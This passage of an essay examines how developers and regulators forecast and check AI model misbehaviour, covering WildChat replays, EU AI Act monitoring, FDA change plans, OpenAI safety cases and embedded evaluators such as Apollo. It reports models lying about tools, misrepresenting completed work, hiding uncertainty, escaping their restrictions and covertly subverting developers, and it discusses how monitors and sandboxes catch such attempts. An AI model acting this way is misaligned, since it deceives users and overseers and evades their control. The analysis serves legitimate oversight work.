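WildChat is a much poorer guide to how models behave when they use tools to carry out tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to such tasks, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, since most of those categories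 are among the six. They may have averaged the two figures differently.

Outsiders usually can't read the model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. In the study with five models, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled in one category, concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts from the user.

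All these error figures depend on data that only OpenAI has. An independent researcher could use WildChat to forecast how a new model will behave, but could not check the forecast without that data. OpenAI also ran the WildChat replays with its full set of safeguards, which outside researchers might not be able to reproduce.

Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the models' ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. It is more reassuring that the ranking matched results from Petri, a testing tool developed by the rival company Anthropic, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The close agreement is surprising because Petri makes up conversations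 designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely be measuring common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

### What current rules and commitments require

Regulators could give outsiders the access they lack, or require developers to state expectations. The table compares four sets of requirements and commitments with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4.

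| | Prior statement | Number | Refuting observation | Monitoring | Consequence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring plan, expected accuracy | Accuracy level | Left to the provider | Required | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | Authorities can inspect the documents |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Risk assessment | Optional for most risks | Left to the developer | Expected of signatories | Reassess the risk | External evaluators and the EU's AI Office |
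| US FDA change control plan | Planned changes and their tests | Acceptance criteria | An update fails a criterion | Part of the update procedures | The update can't go out under the plan | FDA reviews the plan |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | Safety documentation | Blocking thresholds | Left to the developer | Live, during training | Pause or veto | Outside evaluators since November 2026 |
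| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecast | Registered forecast | 20 rates | Only for the three hypotheses | Two weeks of conversations | None registered | Public register, private data |

#### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. *Article 72* requires their providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. Providers must follow a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Authorities can ask to see that documentation, but the public can't.

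This comes close to requiring an expectation. Annex IV of the Act requires the documentation to include the provider's expected overall level of accuracy, and accuracy is among the requirements that monitoring must cover. But the provider decides how large a shortfall would count as a failure. Suppose a provider expects 99.98 per cent of answers to be correct and measures 99.96 per cent. It could say that the system is performing almost exactly as expected, although the error rate is twice what it expected.

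The European Commission could settle this in its template for monitoring plans. The original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, called for a binding template by 2 February 2026. According to a commentary on *Article 72*, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and requires the Commission to issue only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. The high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). If the template arrives on time, the first providers to face these obligations will have three months to adapt their plans to it.

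Spain's AI regulator has already published a guide to monitoring plans. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, a provider should track indicators, keep logs, set up automatic alerts and test the system periodically. A provider could do all of this without writing down the values it expects. The Commission could fill this gap by adding two columns to its template, one for each indicator's expected value and one for the value that would prove the expectation wrong.

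Regulators have some reason to hesitate over numbers. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use. NIST also found that the companies involved in a system often hold different information. If the benefits agency bought its model from another company, for example, the agency would have the logs, but only the supplier might know that it had changed the model in week three. An expectation is hard to check unless the contract obliges the supplier to report such changes to the agency.

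#### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 fall under a separate part of the Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each major risk is, but they may do so in words such as "low", which monitoring can hardly refute. The code is more specific about capabilities. It divides risks into tiers, and developers have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a developer estimates 2029 and has such a model in 2027, the Commission can see that the estimate was wrong.

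Measure 3.5 of the code covers monitoring after release. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Commission's AI Office explained in July 2026 that this can include analysing how people use a model, and that the results feed into the risk assessment. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU's rules and a Californian law. The framework applies risk assessments to models OpenAI has released and to some that it uses only internally.

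The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of which concerned external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It could then try Chan's exam by asking the developer to predict the results before it runs the tests, though it is less clear whether it could force the developer to answer.

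#### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device makers in the United States normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking another authorisation.

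Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of 1,000 scans. If a version finds only 87 per cent, the company can't release it under the plan.

This scheme comes closest of the official ones to a falsifiable expectation with a consequence for failure. The FDA, which is outside the company, reads the criteria in advance, a failed test stops the update, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new application. But the 90 per cent is a minimum for a laboratory test. The company doesn't have to predict how many strokes the new version will miss in hospitals, where the scanners and patients may differ from those in the test set.

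#### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions, OpenAI set out what it thinks developers should document before they continue a frontier training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

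OpenAI's recommendations are stronger on consequences than on predictions. OpenAI recommends tracking how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and setting thresholds that would block the run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders review the safety case and each can veto the run, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Tamper-proof records of what the agents did would help later investigations. A company can set up all of these alarms and controls without stating what it expects to happen.

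The guidelines also include written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Each dissenter could add the observation that would prove them right. The company would then have a list of observations that would refute the expectation, written by people with no wish to see the run succeed.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any forbidden attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. If a forecast of incidents includes only successful escapes, a better sandbox lowers the count even when the model tries to escape more often.

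By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review for a model to advance from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes act on bad results. But the people who make and review these decisions belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it.

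### Evaluators inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from within. In a second post, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by assessing four claims:

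- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Observation could refute some of these claims. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Apollo could test the claim about detection the way the benefits agency tests its screening model, by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch. The claim about tests depends on what "strong" means, which Apollo and OpenAI should define before Apollo starts. Otherwise, whenever the model passed a test, OpenAI could call the test strong and Apollo could call it weak.

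Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. If Apollo learned something only from conversations with employees, it can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI refused to do so. These terms prevent OpenAI from secretly suppressing a result, although readers may still have to trust Apollo about evidence they can't see.

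In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements give less access than that, although he approves of the four organisations and the questions they will study. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord it and other companies signed at the White House.

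The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they won't show whether OpenAI can predict how its models behave in ChatGPT. Evaluators with access to a random sample of conversations could check such a forecast by running OpenAI's graders on the sample and then reading some of the replies the graders passed. OpenAI would have to protect its users' privacy, perhaps by letting the evaluators read de-identified conversations on its premises and take away only the totals.
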